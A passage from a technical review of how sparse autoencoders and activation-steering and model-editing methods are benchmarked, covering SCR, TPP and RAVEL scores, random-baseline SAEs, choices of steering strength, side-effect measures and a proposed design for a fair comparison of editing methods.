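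Small differences are another matter. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, three times each with different seeds. Only seven of 34 scores could reliably tell the four apart, and four of those measure reconstruction. With SCR at 10 features, each of the three rounds of training produced a different winner. (This alone proves little, since random rankings would produce three different winners 38 per cent of the time.)

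### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin also followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction and probing improved as expected, but the removal scores often fell. The table shows the average change per billion tokens, excluding the first 100 million. BatchTopK is a variant of the top-k SAE that applies its limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens.

| Features removed | TPP, range over four SAEs | SCR, the two BatchTopK SAEs |
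|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.010 to +0.039 | −0.065 and −0.033 |
| 20 | −0.017 to +0.014 | −0.065 and −0.070 |
| 50 | −0.048 to −0.021 | −0.077 and −0.066 |
| 500 | −0.062 to −0.026 | −0.038 and −0.060 |

The 2024 paper reported the opposite, that both scores rise during training. The two findings may be compatible, since a quick rise followed by a slow decline would fit both. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs reached 85 per cent of their SHIFT score within the first 20 million tokens, a period that Chanin's slopes leave out.

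Chanin thinks the decline shows that the scores reflect something other than quality. But more training may actually make an SAE worse at removal. As dictionaries get larger, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this is why SCR falls with dictionary size for most designs. If longer training also splits features, removing ten of them would leave more of the gender signal behind, and the lower score would be correct.

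But splitting should do the most harm when $N$ is small, and TPP shows the reverse, with gains at 10 features and losses from 50 upwards. The TPP pattern is more likely to arise because $N$ is fixed. If training gathers the information about nurses into five features, a test that removes 50 also deletes 45 others. If some of those matter to the other professions, the score would fall because the SAE had improved.

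### SAEs with known true features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. Chanin therefore also used artificial activations, each a sum of a few directions from a known list of 16,384. He trained 35 SAEs on them, measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones, and checked whether SAEs with closer matches got higher scores. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the two measures rank the SAEs in the same order and −1 means they rank them in reverse order.

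- SCR had a correlation of +0.65 with 10 features, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500.
- TPP had −0.03, +0.46 and +0.60 at the same settings.
- Probing for single true features had between +0.49 and +0.76, depending on how many SAE features the classifier could use.

SCR with 10 features looks acceptable here, but when Chanin also scored a perfect SAE made from the true directions, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it. The fixed $N$ could also explain this, because a perfect SAE keeps a simple concept in one feature, so removing nine others can only do harm.

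The checks conflict for TPP with 500 features. Its scores track quality fairly well on the artificial data (a correlation of +0.60), but on Gemma they fall throughout training. They also correlate with quality at +0.71 for concepts that the SAEs were too small to include, where there should be no correlation, so the +0.60 is hard to trust.

The artificial data has its own arbitrary settings. When Chanin changed how often features occur or how much their strength varies, SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, although each variation had only five trained SAEs. Even so, the case against SCR is strong with 50 or more features. It is weaker with 10 or 20, where large score differences between designs may still be informative.

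### Reliable tests that ignore the direction

Chanin's most useful experiment for model editing is in an appendix. He took a working SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature was active on the same texts but wrote another feature's direction. He also built an SAE with random weights and the same number of active features. The table uses a reduced version of the benchmark, with 10 features removed for SCR and TPP.

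| SAE | Probing, 113 datasets | Interpretability | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The shuffled SAE would be useless for steering, because turning up its baseball feature would add some unrelated direction. But its probing and interpretability scores are as good as the original's, since both tests depend only on when a feature is active. Users therefore can't rely on the measure Chanin recommends most to judge whether an SAE is good for editing. Similarly, AxBench found that choosing better detectors didn't improve steering.

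SCR and TPP do detect the shuffle, but the evidence for TPP is weak because the working SAE's score varied by 0.029 between runs. RAVEL also detects it and has very little noise, so it is the best of these measures for questions about editing. However, its separate scores for the intended change and for side effects are noisier, each varying by 2 to 3 per cent.

### Partly random SAEs

A completely random SAE is easy to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built stronger baselines by keeping one part of the SAE random and training the rest normally.

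- In the frozen decoder, the features' directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to activate them.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide when each feature is active are random. The SAE learns the activation thresholds and the directions.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

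If the usual measures show that an SAE has found meaningful features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three easily. The table gives results, averaged over three seeds, for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 features trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
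| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

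Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing (the RAVEL test). Each comparison uses the best baseline for that measure, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three. The soft-frozen SAE, the best baseline on RAVEL, is 13 points behind the trained SAE on probing with five features. Across all their models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one feature and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

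The raw RAVEL scores also understate the difference between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. If doing nothing scores about 0.5 here too, the trained SAE gains 0.22 over that and the frozen decoder gains only 0.05. On layer 19 of the same model and on Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The baselines match the trained SAEs there, probably because none of the SAEs could make the edits.

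The soft-frozen decoder is the real challenge, since it matches the trained SAE on RAVEL at layer 12, where the edits work. But it is less random than it sounds. A direction $d$ at the limit of its constraint has the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so $u$ can point almost exactly at a true feature. The result has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. The trained SAEs in Chanin's artificial data averaged between 0.56 and 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of reaching a given true direction exactly, which is correct, but it can get close enough to be useful.

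They also tested tighter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.681, even though the learned part of each direction can then be no more than about 0.31. So fairly small changes to random directions are enough for many of these edits. RAVEL also learns which features to swap, and with 74,000 to choose from, it can combine many imprecise ones. Some of the score comes from this selection step and would appear with almost any large dictionary.

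### What a score can show next to a random baseline

A RAVEL score of 0.73 still means that the edits worked to that extent. If swapping some features makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French, a user who only wants that edit has no reason to care whether the directions started out random. But the score doesn't show that the SAE succeeded because it had found the model's own features, since an SAE with mostly random directions does equally well. Korznikov and colleagues draw this conclusion, and they present it as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general.

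Their experiment on artificial data supports this. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the 3,200 true features, and almost all of those they recovered were among the most frequent. The fourth, a top-k SAE, explained the same share of the variance and recovered 43 per cent of the features. An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the rare concepts, as the London boroughs with no feature in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE also suggest.

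The frozen-decoder baseline is also a better zero point than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probing with one feature scores 0.721 for the trained SAE and 0.692 for the frozen decoder. Only the difference of 0.029 can count as evidence for learned directions, and it isn't statistically significant over three seeds. With five features, the gap grows to 0.052. A new SAE design that raises the score by 0.01 could be a real improvement, but it would take many more runs to show it.

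Korznikov and colleagues didn't run SCR or TPP on their baselines. Doing so would be a good test of both scores, because they require the chosen features to contain the whole concept. Swapping a few imprecise features may be enough to move Paris to Japan, but zeroing them would probably leave much of the gender signal in place. If the partly random SAEs did badly on SCR with 10 or 20 features, that would be a reason to repair the score, with more datasets and a better rule for choosing $N$, before giving it up.

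## Steering strength: how the chosen setting changes which method wins

Unlike a RAVEL swap, steering requires someone to choose a strength. AxBench chose it separately for each concept. Other benchmarks use one strength per method for all concepts, or the highest strength each method can reach within a shared limit on damage. The same methods can rank differently under these rules.

### Why a strength of 5 has no fixed meaning

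Steering adds $\alpha w$ to the activation, so the size of the push depends on the length of $w$ as well as on $\alpha$. Doubling $w$ and halving $\alpha$ gives the same edit. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best strength for each of several methods on the same Llama 2 model. A version of difference-in-means did best at a strength of 1. PCA (principal component analysis), which takes the direction along which the activations vary most, did best at 20 and would probably have seemed to do nothing at 1. A principal component normally has length one, while the difference between two averages can have any length.

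Scaling every direction to length one solves only part of the problem. Activations usually get longer in later layers because each layer adds to the residual stream, so the same push is a smaller share of the activation there. Features also differ in scale, so clamping to 10 doubles the peak activation of a feature that normally peaks at 5 but weakens one that normally peaks at 50.

The strength needed also varies between features of one SAE. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, took 100 features related to refusal from a Gemma Scope SAE and looked for the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. It was 2 for 23 of the features, 3 for 39, 5 for 25 and 10 for one. The other 12 never got there, even at 20. If the effect doesn't fade as strength increases, a study that used 2 throughout would conclude that 23 per cent of these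 features can steer refusal, and a study that used 5 would say 87 per cent. (The true strengths are probably somewhat lower, since the keyword search that counted refusals caught only 57.5 per cent of them.)

### Equal strength and equal damage

Here is an invented example with two methods, graded as in AxBench.

| Method | Strength | Concept grade | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
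| A | 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

At a steering strength of 2, method A beats method B 1.2 to 0.5. If each method is instead allowed to lower fluency by 0.2 points, B wins 1.0 to 0.6.

The comparison at equal strength depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Tripling the length of B's direction moves the last row from strength 6 to strength 2, and B then wins at equal strength too, even though its edits are the same. The comparison at equal damage doesn't change.

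### Equal length and equal effect on the output

Zhang and colleagues, whose October 2026 study rescaled the same edit in two ways and got different results, also tried other definitions of equal strength and a second task. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope, another public collection, for Llama 3.1 8B. In one task the model chooses between "is" and "are" when a second noun stands between the subject and the verb. In the other it chooses between "himself" and "herself". With an invented sentence, an edit works like this:

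1. Run the model on "The doctors near the lawyer", where it prefers "are", and record the values $z_j$ of a small, fixed group $G$ of features.
2. Run it on "The doctor near the lawyer", where it prefers "is", and record the same features.
3. In the second run, add the difference to the activations, multiplied by a scale factor $s$:

$$h' = h + s\sum_{j \in G}\left(z_j^{plural} - z_j^{singular}\right) d_j$$

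4. Check whether the model now ranks "are" above "is".

The reference edit takes its feature values from the SAE's encoder, with $s = 1$. The alternative takes them from non-negative least squares, a slower search that rebuilds the activation at least as accurately. Both edits use the same features and directions, but their pushes differ in length, so their effects may differ too. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the alternative in four ways and measured the remaining gap between its effect and the reference edit's. The table gives the average gap in logits.

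| What they made equal | "is" or "are", Llama, 304 inputs | "himself" or "herself", Gemma, 24 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of the push | 0.181 | 0.085 |
| Length of the push at each token | Between 0.021 and 0.181 | 0.012 |
| Change in the next-token probabilities | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| The same change, ignoring the two answers | 0.029 | Not compared on these inputs |

They measured the change in probabilities by KL divergence, the same sum that Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used to catch side effects of ROME.

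The best control for "is" and "are" is to equalise the change in the output, while for the pronouns it is to equalise the length of the pushes at each token. In the pronoun task the two pushes pointed in almost the same direction but spread their length differently over the tokens, and a single scale factor can't correct that. Ignoring the two answers brought the edits closer together for "is" and "are", but on a set of 40 pronoun inputs it left them further apart than no rescaling did. The reason for this reversal is uncertain, because the pronoun results come from few inputs and the model and features differ as well as the task.

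Most of these gaps are small compared with the edit's effect, and they matter mainly when the two answers are nearly tied. This is why equal total length failed to switch 11 of the 175 answers that the reference edit switched.

Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference in a harder test. They constructed feature values that rebuilt the activation as well as the reference did, and whose push had the same length as the reference's at every token but pointed as far away from it as their search could find. On 77 of 478 inputs to Gemma 2 9B, one edit switched the answer and the other didn't. After the edits were rescaled to equalise the change in output, they disagreed on 8 inputs. Another 26 were excluded because no scale factor in the permitted range achieved a match. Two edits can therefore have the same length at every token and still differ in how strongly they affect the output.

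Equalising the output is also a problem, because the output includes the answers being tested. If researchers force two edits to change the probabilities of all tokens equally, they force much of the agreement they then measure. Equalising also requires a separate scale factor for every input. When Zhang and colleagues instead used other sentences to choose a single factor, the average gap on Gemma 2 9B fell only from 0.876 to 0.704, and it grew on 216 of 346 inputs.

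If the definition of equal strength can change the result for two versions of one edit, it probably matters more for methods that find their directions in quite different ways. The study doesn't rank rival steering methods, though, and an edit can agree with the encoder's edit without being correct.

### One strength per method, tested under stress

FaithSteer-BENCH, which appeared in March 2026, evaluates steering methods for users who must commit to one setting. For each method and model, Ding and colleagues choose the strength that works best on calibration data and then keep it fixed. They test four methods on multiple-choice questions about eight behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. The main measure is the average probability of the target answer.

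The stress tests keep the target behaviour the same but change the conditions. They give the model a role or a rule to follow, replace the options A and B with 1 and 2, translate the questions into Chinese, or encode them in Base64, which turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. One test instead recomputes the steering direction from a small part of the data.

A method must meet three requirements. On clean data, it must raise the target behaviour enough, reach a probability of at least 0.70 and work consistently. It may lose at most 2 percentage points on general ability tests. In its worst stress test, it must keep at least 80 per cent of its score on clean data.

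Only difference-in-means and a linear probe, which Ding and colleagues call CAA and ITI, went through every stress test, and only for refusal. Two methods on four models make eight combinations. The last column is recalculated without the Base64 test.

| Model | Method | Probability of refusal answer, unsteered to steered | Worst share retained | Worst share without Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
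| Llama 2 7B | Difference-in-means | 0.65 to 0.77 | 66% | 82% |
| Llama 2 7B | Linear probe | 0.65 to 0.77 | 66% | 77% |
| Llama 2 13B | Difference-in-means | 0.67 to 0.75 | 64% | 89% |
| Llama 2 13B | Linear probe | 0.67 to 0.75 | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Difference-in-means | 0.62 to 0.66 | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Linear probe | 0.62 to 0.65 | 75% | 91% |
| Gemma 7B | Difference-in-means | 0.42 to 0.58 | 83% | 83% |
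| Gemma 7B | Linear probe | 0.42 to 0.64 | 72% | 86% |

All eight combinations increased refusal on clean data, and seven failed the stress test. None had passed the clean gate either, so none met the benchmark's standard even before the stress test.

The seven failures depend almost entirely on the Base64 test. Without it, seven of the eight combinations pass. With the questions encoded, every combination scored between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. The models probably couldn't read the encoded questions, steered or not, but the tables of stress results have no row for the unsteered model that would settle it. If every method falls to about 0.5, the one with the lowest clean score retains the largest share of it, and the only combination that passed, difference-in-means on Gemma 7B, did have the lowest clean score. A method that just met the clean requirement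 of 0.70 would need 0.56 under Base64 to pass, which is more than guessing would give.

The rule for choosing the strength also matters. Ding and colleagues chose it by the target behaviour alone and checked the damage afterwards. On Llama 2 7B, the linear probe and difference-in-means both raised refusal to 0.77, but ability test scores fell 11 percentage points with the probe and rose 1.5 with difference-in-means. A weaker setting might have let the probe pass the damage check with slightly less refusal. A setting that suits most behaviours can also be wrong for one of them. At its chosen strength, PCA made the same model refuse less often than without steering.

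### When eleven side effects count

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026), a different team from the one that built QAEdit, compared 23 methods over a range of strengths in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They reused AxBench's 500 concepts, so SAE features again cover every concept but have poor labels. But DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both the positive and the negative training examples, and GPT-4o mini graded the replies, which avoids AxBench's problems with authorship.

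AxBench's instruction and fluency grades are two of the eleven side effects. The others are scores for knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, following precise instructions and avoiding common misconceptions, two measures of social bias, and the rates at which the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. Yang and colleagues express each change as a share of the measure's range $s_j$ and take the average:

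$$\text{side effects} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss on measure } j}{s_j}$$

When fluency and accuracy are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.6 on its original 0-to-2 scale is a drop of 0.1, the same as a fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent.

The ranking already shifts when outputs are scored only on fluency and relevance to the instruction. The table shows some of the methods on Gemma 2 9B, with 50 concepts and English instructions. Each method runs at the strength that gave it the best overall score, and each figure is the change from the unsteered model.

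| Method | Strength | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 2.5 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Prompt written by a model | – | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed prompt | – | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| RePS | 12 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.6 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Difference-in-means | 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
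| SAE feature | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

RePS trains a direction on preferences between replies. A-PSR learns to imitate the effect of a steering prompt and adjusts how strongly it steers at each token. The model-written prompt ranks ninth among all 23 methods by gain in concept but second by overall score, behind A-PSR.

With all eleven side effects included, A-PSR's lead becomes a trade-off between expressing the concept and avoiding damage. On the full concept list, it raises the concept grade by 1.30 on the 9-billion-parameter model, with average damage of 0.12 across the side effects. At every strength, any activation method that expressed the concept more than the model-written prompt also did more damage. This result doesn't depend much on weighting the side effects equally. When Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, it held for more than 99 per cent of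 them on both models. With weights concentrated on a few measures, it still held for 89 per cent on the smaller model and 92 per cent on the larger.

Someone who needs the concept in nearly every reply may still accept A-PSR's side effects. Each prompt was also tested at only one setting, although a prompt's wording works rather like a steering strength. The fixed prompt tells the model to mention the concept even when it makes no sense, and the replies express the concept more but are much less relevant than those from the model-written prompt. A fairer test would use several prompts, from a gentle hint to an order, and check whether they beat A-PSR when they match its level of concept expression.

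The choice of layer may have favoured some methods too. Yang and colleagues steered all single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, because the developers of three of the methods had trained and tested at that layer. Another layer might have been better for difference-in-means.

### Three rules for setting the strength

These studies and AxBench use different rules, and each rule answers a different practical question.

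| Rule | Question it answers | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Best strength for each edit | How well can this method do if someone tunes every edit? | Methods whose best strength varies between edits, such as single SAE features |
| One strength per method | How well does it work with a default setting? | Methods with a consistent scale, and prompts, which need no setting |
| Equal side effects | How much control does a given amount of damage buy? | Precise methods, and methods whose damage the test doesn't measure |

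Suppose method C scores 1.0 on each of two edits at a strength of 2. Method D can score 1.2 on both, but it needs a strength of 2 for one and 10 for the other, and it scores 0.2 at the wrong setting. D wins by 1.2 to 1.0 if the strength is tuned for each edit, but C wins by an average of 1.0 to 0.7 if both edits must use the same strength.

Both results are useful, but to different people. An engineer making one lasting change to a chatbot has time to tune the steering strength, which in AxBench meant grading 70 replies per concept. A company that lets users type in any concept can't do this each time, so it needs a method that works at its default setting. If researchers tune each edit but don't report how many trials it took, readers can't tell how much work the method requires.

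Equal side effects seems to be the best of the three rules for comparing methods in general, because it doesn't depend on the units of the strength. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) use a version of it in *SteeringSafety*. They measure how much each combination of layer and strength changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions, discard combinations with an average KL divergence above 0.1, and choose the best of the rest on validation data. Because these instructions are unrelated to the target behaviour, the rule avoids the circularity of matching outputs on the test itself.

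Methods held to the same cap can still do different amounts of damage, since one may stop far below the cap while another reaches it. The range of strengths tested can also limit a method before the cap does. In SteeringSafety, Siu and colleagues tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3 for every method that adds a direction. Ding and colleagues found that PCA worked best at a strength of 20 on Qwen2.5 7B, which both teams tested. If both teams scaled the direction in the same way, Siu and colleagues never tested PCA near its best strength.

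The rule also covers only measured damage. Siu and colleagues apply their cap by default, but steering against hallucination still moved political answers by up to 25 per cent to the right or 28 per cent to the left, depending on the model.

Two methods that do equal damage on one kind of input may do unequal damage on another. Yang and colleagues set the strengths on English instructions, then tested Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. On Gemma 2 2B, S-PSR and SSV, which each train a direction, reduced fluency in English by similar amounts, 0.38 and 0.35 points. In the other languages, S-PSR reduced it by 0.34 points and SSV by 0.52.

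## How to design a fair comparison of editing methods

In 2024, Casper asked for work that starts from a predetermined set of edits and then tries to make them with an SAE, and this still seems not to have been done. No published study seems to try one list of edits with SAE features, a weight editor, fine-tuning and a prompt, though several papers run part of this comparison. *SAKE* (2025) compares activation steering with ROME and MEMIT on factual edits, but without an SAE. *RealControlBench* (2026) compares prompting with SAE steering and five other steering methods, but not with a weight editor. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering vectors, and its human raters found prompts with a few worked examples the most effective.

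### The closest published study

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, come closest. They make factual edits from existing lists with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, again as a sum of a few features. An edit takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the edit prompt and trace which features contributed to the old answer.
2. Keep the ones that are active at the last token of the subject's name.
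3. Train new output directions for these features until the model gives the new answer.
4. On every later prompt, trace the contributing features again. If the features shared with a saved edit make up more than a quarter of the two sets combined, apply that edit.

The table shows their results, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 successive edits from CounterFact. MELO, like GRACE, stores its edits outside the original weights.

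| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 100 | 87 | 95 |
| AlphaEdit | 98 | 40 | 46 |
| MELO | 90 | 60 | 48 |
| GRACE | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 37 | 13 | 2 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 1 |

SCAN's lead is very large, but some of the competing methods ran under poor conditions. MEMIT made its edits in successive batches of 100, although it can make thousands at once and did better that way on QAEdit. It also used the same settings on all three models, while SCAN's settings varied by model. The fine-tuning baseline changed only the last layer, and there was no prompting baseline. Liu, Zhong and colleagues chose step 2 after checking several rules on the first 1,000 records of CounterFact, and they don't say whether the 1,000 test edits used different records.

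Step 3 also makes the study's question slightly different from Casper's. The features determine where and when to apply an edit, but the edit's content comes from ordinary training, so a high score doesn't show that the dictionary already had a usable direction for "Rome".

### Drawing the edits

A study that avoids these problems could use Llama 3.1 8B, which has public SAEs. Gemma 2 also has them, but it might put the weight editor at a disadvantage. When Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit on Gemma 2 2B, it reached only 45 per cent efficacy. They suspect the cause is a normalisation step after each MLP, which rescales the edit in a way that AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for.

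Someone with no method in the comparison should organise it and prepare the edits:

1. Take CounterFact and remove the facts that the unedited model gets wrong. This filter doesn't depend on any editing method.
2. Draw 500 of the remaining edits at random, 100 for tuning and 400 for the test.
3. Write down what counts as success.
4. Publish the success rule, the tuning edits and a cryptographic hash of the test edits before anyone runs a method.

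The random draw removes the streetlight problem, because nobody picks an edit for having a good feature. Publishing first prevents researchers from dropping awkward edits or loosening the success rule after seeing the results. The hash is a short string computed from the file. It doesn't reveal the edits, but changing any of them would change the hash, so anyone can check afterwards that the organiser kept to the list.

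Keeping the test edits secret stops teams from tuning on them. But CounterFact has been public since 2022, so a team could practise on all of it. A more careful organiser would write new records in the same format and keep them private, as MIB does.

The success rule has to be strict enough to catch the failures that CounterFact missed. An edit could count as successful only if the model, writing freely, gives the new answer to the edit prompt and both paraphrases, and gives the same answers as the unedited model to at least nine of ten neighbourhood prompts. Five of these ten could begin with the edited fact, as in CounterFact+. The nine-out-of-ten threshold is arbitrary, but that does much less harm than picking a threshold afterwards, even a sensible one. The organiser should therefore announce the threshold in advance, and should report the separate rates as well.

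If a team finds no usable feature for an edit, that edit counts as a failure, because a user who wanted it would get nothing. The same applies when a weight editor can't run on the model or a prompt no longer fits in the context. The organiser can still report coverage separately, so readers can see whether an SAE lacks features or has features that don't work.

A list of facts would be a poor test of what SAE features do best, so the study also needs a list of edits to tone and topic. These edits shouldn't come from feature labels. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking its concepts from SAE descriptions and offers SteerEval, a list that starts from behaviours and arranges them by level of detail. The organiser would draw 500 edits from SteerEval too and report the results for the two lists separately.

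### Running the methods on equal terms

For the edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the methods would work as follows.

| Method | What the team does |
|---|---|
| SAE features | At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", turns down features that mark places in Paris and turns up features that mark places in Rome |
| Weight editor | Runs AlphaEdit, which restricts each weight change to directions that a sample of existing facts doesn't use |
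| Fine-tuning | Trains a LoRA on sentences that place the tower in Rome |
| Prompting | Puts "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" before the user's question |
| Random features | Does the same as the first row with random features and a push of the same length |

The SAE edit applies only where the tower's name appears, so that it doesn't also change where the model places the Louvre. The prompting row tests the simplest version of an established approach. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) includes one such method, IKE, as a baseline alongside MEMIT and AlphaEdit.

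Every team gets the same 40 labelled sentences per edit. If only the SAE team could use labels to find its features, nobody could tell whether its results came from the features or the labels. Supporters of SAEs might object that the main advantage of SAEs is that they need few labels. The organiser can test that claim by repeating the study with two labelled sentences per edit.

Every team also gets the same number of tuning trials, say 50, on the 100 tuning edits. Trying a new layer, steering strength or prompt wording counts as one trial. This limit removes the advantage a method gets when its own developers run the comparison. The limit isn't perfectly fair, because a prompt may be close to its best after five trials while an SAE edit with many settings is still improving after 50. If each team publishes its best score after every trial, readers can see which methods were still improving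 when the trials ran out. The organiser should also announce in advance whether teams may set the strength separately for each edit, since that choice alone can determine which method wins.

The random features show how much of the SAE's success comes from choosing the right ones. If edits succeed 5 per cent of the time with random features and 20 per cent with the chosen ones, the choice accounts for 15 percentage points. *Editing the Goal* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, also tested random features. The researchers switched off 40 features one at a time, most of them picked for their link to the word that names the robot's goal and eight picked at random. In 39 of the 40 cases, the robot still completed its original task at least 80 per cent of the time, so hardly any of the chosen features mattered by themselves.

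The size of a random edit matters too. With one type of SAE in the same study, random edits were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the change produced by replacing the word. Edits that large could break the model and make almost any chosen feature look precise by comparison. The team could run the same search on a partly random SAE, like those of Korznikov and colleagues, as a tougher control.

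### How many edits are enough

All methods attempt the same edits, so two methods can be compared edit by edit. Edits on which both succeed or both fail don't show which method is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the edits on which one succeeds and the other fails, and checks whether these successes are split evenly between the two methods.

Suppose method A makes 60 per cent of the edits and method B makes 50 per cent. They disagree on 30 per cent, with A alone succeeding on 20 per cent and B alone on 10. Write $d$ for the share of disagreements and $g$ for the gap between the success rates. The usual formula for the number of edits is

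$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With $d = 0.3$ and $g = 0.1$,

$$n = \frac{(1.074 + 0.453)^2}{0.01} \approx 233$$

so about 235 edits are enough. Of these, about 70 would be disagreements, and A would be expected to win 47 of them and B 23. If A won only 43 and B won 27, the difference would not be significant.

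The number depends heavily on the gap and on how often the methods disagree.

| Share of edits on which the methods disagree | Edits needed for a 10-point gap | Edits needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 116 | 469 |
| 30% | 234 | 940 |
| 50% | 391 | 1,568 |

The 100 tuning edits give a rough estimate of the share of disagreements, which is unknown before the study. Testing each method on its own random set of edits would be wasteful, because each method would need 388 edits to detect the same gap between 60 and 50 per cent.

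Four methods make six pairs, and six tests at the 5 per cent level would produce too many false alarms. Dividing that level by six raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.64, and the study then needs about 360 edits, so 400 test edits is a reasonable number. With 400 edits, each method's own success rate still has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

The formula assumes that the edits are independent. Repeated subjects are a minor problem, since *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) counts 20,391 different subjects among CounterFact's 21,919 records. But many edits are of the same type, such as changing someone's mother tongue, and a method that does well on one of them will probably do well on the others. The real margins are therefore somewhat wider. Each edit should also start from a fresh copy of the model, because damage from earlier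 edits would otherwise make all the later results correlated.

### The cost of an edit

Success rates leave out cost, which for SAEs falls almost entirely before the first edit. If a method costs $F$ to set up and $c$ for each edit, its average cost over $N$ edits is

$$\frac{F}{N} + c$$

The prices in the next table are invented, but they show how the averages behave.

| Method | Set-up cost | Cost per edit | Average over 100 edits | Average over 100,000 edits |
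|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE trained for the purpose | $20,000 | $0.10 | $200.10 | $0.30 |
| Weight editor | $50 | $0.20 | $0.70 | $0.20 |
| Fine-tuning | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Two methods cost the same in total when

$$N = \frac{F_1 - F_2}{c_2 - c_1}$$

At these prices, the SAE breaks even with fine-tuning after 20,000 / 0.90, or about 22,000 edits, and with the weight editor after 199,500. It can break even only because it is cheaper per edit. For someone who downloads a public SAE, the set-up cost is close to zero, and the SAE is the cheapest of the three from the first edit. Each calculation applies to some readers, so the study should report $F$ and $c$ separately and let readers put in their own $N$.

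Prompting also has a cost per call, because the model has to read the added sentence each time. At an invented price of $0.10 per million tokens, a 15-token sentence costs $1.50 over a million calls. That is more than a weight edit costs in the table, but prompting is far cheaper for a fact that comes up only a few thousand times.

A method that costs little per attempt may still be expensive if most of its edits fail. The cost per successful edit is the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate, so a method that costs $0.30 per attempt and works 20 per cent of the time costs $1.50 per successful edit.

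### Testing whether a method adds to the toolkit

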